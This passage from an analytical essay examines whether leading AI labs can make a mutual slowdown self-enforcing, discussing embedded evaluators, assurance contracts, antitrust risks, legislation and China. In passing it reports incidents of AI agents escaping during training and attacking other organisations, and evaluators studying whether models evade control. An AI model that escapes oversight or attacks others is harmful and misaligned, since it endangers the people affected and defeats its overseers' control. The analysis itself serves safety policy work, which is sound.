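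By 5 December, none of Google, xAI, Meta or the main Chinese developers was known to have postponed a training run or adopted a waiting period in response. Five days is too short to conclude much, because companies plan large training runs well in advance. The twelve weeks since the September endorsements are more informative. In that time, OpenAI stopped training after an escape and held back a model that failed its tests, and Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and then delayed its model. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have taken a comparable step, although Hassabis and Musk had both endorsed the essay.

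Chinese developers were never part of the agreement. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay could use up between 12 and 23 percent of it, or far less if Lifland's estimate is correct. The size of the lead also limits how long American labs could keep matching one another's delays. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The White House has at least arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

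### Which beliefs each step could have changed

Nobody surveyed lab leaders before and after these events, so the effects on their beliefs have to be inferred from what each step revealed:

| Step | Beliefs about what rivals approve of | Beliefs about what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Some change, since senior researchers at several labs wanted the option to slow down | Little change |
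| Amodei's essay and the replies, 12 September | Large change, especially about Musk | Little change beyond Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators |
| OpenAI's training halt, September | Little change | Some change, but only about how OpenAI reacts to its own incidents |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Little change | Some change, since OpenAI gave up a release |
| White House accord, 29 September | Some change, mainly about Meta | None until auditors report |
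| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, 30 November | Little change, since Amodei's views were known | Some change, if rivals believe the announcement |
| OpenAI's essay, 30 November | Some change, since it favours limits on superintelligence | Little change |

Companies expressed approval of a slowdown together but acted separately. By October, a lab's leaders had good reason to think that most of their main American competitors wanted a slower pace, or at least wanted to be seen to want one. They had much less reason to expect those competitors to slow down. When people in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment expected others to approve of one thing but do another, they followed what they expected others to do. If lab leaders behave similarly, more declarations will achieve little until some of the companies making them do something that a rival can check.

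Anthropic's delay is hard to check from outside. Competitors can see when it releases a model, but not when it starts pretraining one or whether its researchers observe the 14-day wait. The embedded evaluators could confirm both.

### Conviction, fear of regulation or publicity

The labs' sacrifices suggest a real change of mind. OpenAI held back a product, and Anthropic moved staff and postponed its next model without an incident forcing it to. Amodei also supports rules that would bind his own company, including a government power to block the release or training of dangerous models. But a lab can change its mind about danger for reasons unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI's leaders had watched their own agents attack other organisations, which could have convinced them even if no competitor had written anything.

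Fear of regulation explains the timing of the September agreement better. The agreement came less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, while legislators were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If this explanation is right, the labs' caution should fade with the threat. Anthropic's delay came after the elections, but Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were still growing, so the threat had not gone away.

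Amodei's proposals fit poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because compulsory tests and resident evaluators would be a smaller burden for a rich company than for a new competitor.

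Suspicions that the calls to slow down were publicity began with Anthropic's call in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering only days earlier. But Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised $81 billion and its shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei announced the training delay. The announcement could not have helped sell those shares, and it might have worried the people who had just bought them.

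Publicity can also help a norm work. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a normative expectation with a sanction, because a lab that ignores it loses talented staff. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, which encourages others to race.

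Each explanation fits some of the events. The summer's incidents explain most of what OpenAI did, and political pressure probably helped bring four rival executives together in one day. Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain without some real concern about safety. All of these events can be explained without assuming that one lab slowed down because another did.

### What matching behaviour would look like

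A matching response would be expensive, so another essay would not count. It would also follow a rival's step and have no obvious cause inside the company. If Google DeepMind postponed a training run by several weeks in early 2027 without an incident, a shortage of computing power or a new legal duty, imitation would be a reasonable explanation. That explanation would be more convincing if Google cited Anthropic's delay, or if it had planned to start on time until 30 November.

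Waiting periods offer a clearer test because their lengths can be compared. If xAI or Meta adopted a 14-day wait, it would be hard to explain except as following Anthropic. A company that adopted a ten-day wait would also be following Anthropic, but only partly, as most conditional cooperators in the public goods experiments only partly matched what others contributed.

Rivals could also respond by speeding up. A lab that brought forward a launch to take customers while Anthropic waited would be exploiting that restraint, as players do in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's next decision would then show how far its restraint depends on others. Amodei has said that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to bring security and alignment up to a higher standard. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January before meeting that standard and says it did so because a competitor had moved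 ahead, its restraint will have been conditional on what rivals did.

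## Devices that could make restraint hold without trust

By December 2026 the heads of several leading American labs had said publicly that AI development should slow down, but none could count on the others to slow down. An arrangement among them would be self-enforcing if each lab did best by complying, given what it believed the others would do. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is self-enforcing, but so is mutual racing. To produce restraint, a device therefore has to change what labs believe about one another, what they gain by racing, or both.

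### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. In his plan, they would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Rivals could then base their expectations about the company's conduct on evidence that public documents do not provide.

Testing only finished models comes too late to catch dangers that arise during development. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the danger depends on how well they monitor it.

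Anthropic began admitting evaluators in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce published the terms of their agreements in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

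| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, though Anthropic can remove some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to escape control and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
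| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

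Even under the weaker terms, rivals can judge how much a favourable report is worth, because the evaluators can describe those terms. Apollo Research may explain publicly what it could not assess, and Transluce will list each request for more access and OpenAI's answer. Goodfire will probably tell competitors less, because it will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

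### What a rival learns from an evaluator

Suppose a lab will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that a rival is keeping its promises, as in the two-lab game when the norm cost g is 2. The lab is 50 percent sure, and then an evaluator gives the rival a clean report. If the evaluator never wrongly accuses a company, the report raises the lab's confidence to two-thirds only if the evaluator catches at least half of all violations. An evaluator who sees a few models for six weeks may not catch that many.

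Redactions further reduce what rivals learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say how much they depended on the redacted evidence, but competitors have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Anthropic's fear of helping other developers is legitimate. Evidence that a rival tests carefully makes restraint safer because mutual restraint becomes more likely, but evidence that the rival is about to release a much better model raises the expected loss from waiting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that sees a close competitor may cut its precautions. The METR report contained both kinds of evidence, since it also showed that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which could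 make a competitor hurry.

To confirm that a lab is slowing down, evaluators must know something about how fast its capabilities are advancing. But they could keep their measurements private and publish only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need little more than this to respond to cheating, provided the answer arrives quickly.

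An evaluator that worked at every leading lab could tell each one whether the others were complying. METR comes closest to this. It has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise METR ran in early 2026 in which Google and Meta also took part.

Rivals also have to believe the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

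These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the government behind them. The objections matter less if METR's job is to inform rivals, which does not require the power to stop Anthropic. METR's record is some evidence of its independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called that report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the terms at the time, but it redacted nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement.

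However, AI companies still decide which evaluators get access, and they can turn away the ones they like least. In September, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. The nuclear industry's inspectors had more leverage, because a utility that left their institute risked losing its insurance.

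### A contract that waits for enough signatures

Even with perfect evaluators, each lab might wait for another to go first. An assurance contract deals with this by binding nobody until a stated number of parties have signed. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose four labs can each slow down or race. These are the values to one lab, depending on how many of the other three slow down:

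| Other labs that slow down | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of slowing down | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Value of racing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Racing is worth more in every column, so without a contract all four race and get 2 each. They would get 5 each if they all slowed down. Now they draft a contract that takes effect once three labs have signed, with penalties heavy enough to make signatories comply. Labs that do not sign go on racing. What a lab gains by signing depends on the others:

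- If one other lab signs, or none, the contract never takes effect. Everyone races, and the lab has lost nothing by signing.
- If two others sign, the lab's signature brings the contract into force, and it gets 4 instead of 2.
- If all three others sign, the contract takes effect anyway. The lab gets 5 by signing and 6 by staying out.

If each of the others signs independently with probability q, signing changes the lab's expected payoff by

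2 × 3q²(1 − q) − q³ = q²(6 − 7q).

This is positive as long as q is below 6/7, or about 86 percent. A lab can therefore have serious doubts about its rivals and still do best by signing. If q is 0.6, a lab that slowed down without signing, hoping others would too, would have a 35 percent chance of being joined by fewer than two others, a risk it would avoid by signing.

The contract creates a different temptation, though, because a lab that is almost certain the other three will sign does better by staying out and racing while they wait. Requiring all four signatures would remove this temptation but give every lab a veto. With q at 0.6, the chance that all three of the others sign is only 22 percent, compared with 65 percent for at least two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives 44 named countries this kind of veto. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until all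 of them have ratified it, and several still have not.

It is also much easier to get labs to sign than to get them to comply. With three signatories and no penalty, each gets 4 by slowing down as promised and 5 by secretly racing. If the others discover cheating with probability d and can impose a penalty f, complying is the better choice only when df is greater than 1. With a one in four chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 4, the contract's full value to a signatory. The contract would therefore need evaluators and someone able to punish cheating, as promises do in Han and colleagues' model.

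The contract also doesn't restrain developers who never sign. Suppose a Chinese company catches up while the signatories wait, and this reduces the value of slowing down by 2. Three signatories would then get 2 each, no more than if they had all raced. They could add a clause releasing everyone once an outsider came within, say, three months of the leader. But they would have to estimate the abilities of a foreign company's unreleased models, and a signatory that wanted to leave would have an incentive to overestimate them.

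No frontier developer had publicly announced such a contract by early December 2026. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy has a similar purpose, but it has no signatories and no point at which everyone knows the condition has been met.

### Agreements that competition law may forbid

Labs that signed a contract to slow down might also be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output as one of the clearest violations. Amodei probably meant this when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

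Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that people who think competition harms an industry should ask Congress for an exemption. Labs that agreed to delay launches because haste is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

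Other kinds of cooperation are legally safer. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict them all. Courts are more lenient towards joint technical standards, because they weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The legal risk is greatest for the agreements that would do most to slow a race, such as shared launch dates or limits on the size of training runs. No court has ruled on a pacing agreement between AI labs, so companies might avoid even a lawful plan.

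A lab can slow down on its own and explain why. It has to be more careful about offering to wait if its competitors also wait, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude that nobody accepted. The conditional promises that work best in game theory are therefore among the hardest for companies to discuss directly.

### Recruits who explain their choice

Reputation can put pressure on rivals without any agreement, as when Amodei's recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. This takes little effort, and a lab will keep a practice out of self-interest if it would lose more by alienating recruits than it would gain by dropping the practice. But it works only for practices that outsiders can see, because candidates can't choose a lab for security measures they don't know about.

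Mowshowitz worries that such messages can mislead. Suppose ten engineers tell a rival that they turned it down because it had no embedded evaluators, but only three would have joined if it had. The rival will overestimate how many hires it lost by not having them. This mistake could make the industry safer for a while, and Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good. But a company that embeds evaluators out of an exaggerated fear of losing staff may drop them once it finds that it can recruit well without them.

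Embedded evaluators are a test of this kind of influence. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised to copy Anthropic, well before recruits could have had much effect. Anthropic's example evidently spread the idea quickly, but the programme OpenAI introduced two months later was narrower. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

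Amodei concedes that staying in front to gain more of this influence also speeds up the field. A lab could cite its good influence on rivals to justify almost any amount of racing, and it is hard to measure whether the influence is worth the added speed.

### Turning promises into legal duties

A law can give a lab confidence that rivals it distrusts will hold back, because they face the same penalty. In the two-lab game, if the expected fine for racing is more than 2, a lab does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. It then needs confidence in the regulator instead of the rival. If the regulator catches only half of violations, the actual fine has to exceed 4.

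California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But each company still decides most of what its framework promises, so it can escape a burdensome duty by rewriting the document. A company might also promise less from the start, because an ambitious promise now exposes it to more fines. Those fines are at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size.

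The EU AI Act leaves companies less choice. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any systemic risks they find, and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how in more detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this another way. The act's maximum fines rise with a company's sales, so it could affect a large company's decisions if the company expects the European Commission to enforce it.

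Neither law limits how fast labs can improve their models. The federal law that Amodei proposes would do so, as well as require risk assessments and outside testing. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This rule suits an industry without trust because evaluators can count days more easily than they can judge whether safeguards are adequate. The law would still need to define "significantly", or a lab could avoid the wait by making many small improvements that each fell just below the threshold.

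Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that labs devote to AI research than in blocking models whose safety lags behind their abilities. He also supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks its judgments would inevitably be contested because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Labs would probably dispute a cap on computing power less often, though they might argue about which work counts as research.

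Insurers could do some of what a regulator does. They can charge careless companies more, monitor their conduct, and refuse to pay if they break agreed safety rules. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout does not expect the specialised mutual insurer he proposes to appear unless governments intervene, so he recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes.

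One objection to legal duties is that they may replace goodwill. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that lateness increased and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently saw lateness as a service they could buy. A lab's managers might similarly treat a $1 million fine as the price of a faster launch. In the traffic-light experiments, however, a small chance of punishment made almost no difference, while a large one raised compliance. This suggests that weak penalties are the main danger. A law can also protect goodwill, because executives who want to be careful no longer have to explain to investors why they are doing more than their competitors.

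Another objection, which underlies Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, is that a test programme costing $50 million a year is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a new company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent evaluators but, in White's account, insisted that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". SB 53 partly meets this concern by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. However, a small company can also build a dangerous model, and rivals could cite the exemption as a reason to relax.

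The White House accord combines public promises with the possibility of legislation. President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would supply much of what the accord lacks if it could examine evaluators' full reports and punish companies that broke their promises. If it can only give advice, labs will have little more reason to trust one another than before.

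### Whether restraint in one country is enough

Lifland argues that none of this would suffice without an international agreement. He thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make such systems reliably safe. He considers the American lead over China much too short to allow for a slowdown of that length.

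Amodei is more optimistic about what companies can achieve with the right choices, but his estimates imply a similar difficulty. In September he wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that the American lead is rarely longer than a year, so the United States could gain that much time only if the lead grew or China slowed down too. He wants to preserve the lead through export controls on China while seeking an agreement on safety. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

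Lifland's proposed pause for negotiations would end without an agreement only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan's weakness is that it gives China a reason to prolong the talks while catching up.

China's public statements do not show whether it would negotiate in earnest. White reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused American companies of "fearmongering" in September and said that China had no plans to slow down. But the head of the Ministry of State Security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. A government that fears losing control of AI might want a joint slowdown even without any goodwill towards the United States.

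An agreement between states would have to be more strictly self-enforcing than a contract between companies, because no court can reliably punish a great power. Each government would comply only if it expected to detect cheating early enough to respond. Inspectors could focus on large data centres and their chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory's test results. But inspections might also reveal military or commercial secrets. The United States would have to give up some of its lead, and everyone would wait longer for medical and other benefits from AI.

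The case for an agreement is strongest if safety requires many years of work. If one more year would be enough, a country with a secure lead might be able to do the work without an agreement. Domestic evaluators and enforceable rules would be useful either way, since a government that cannot tell whether its own companies are slowing down has little to offer another government in exchange for a slowdown there.
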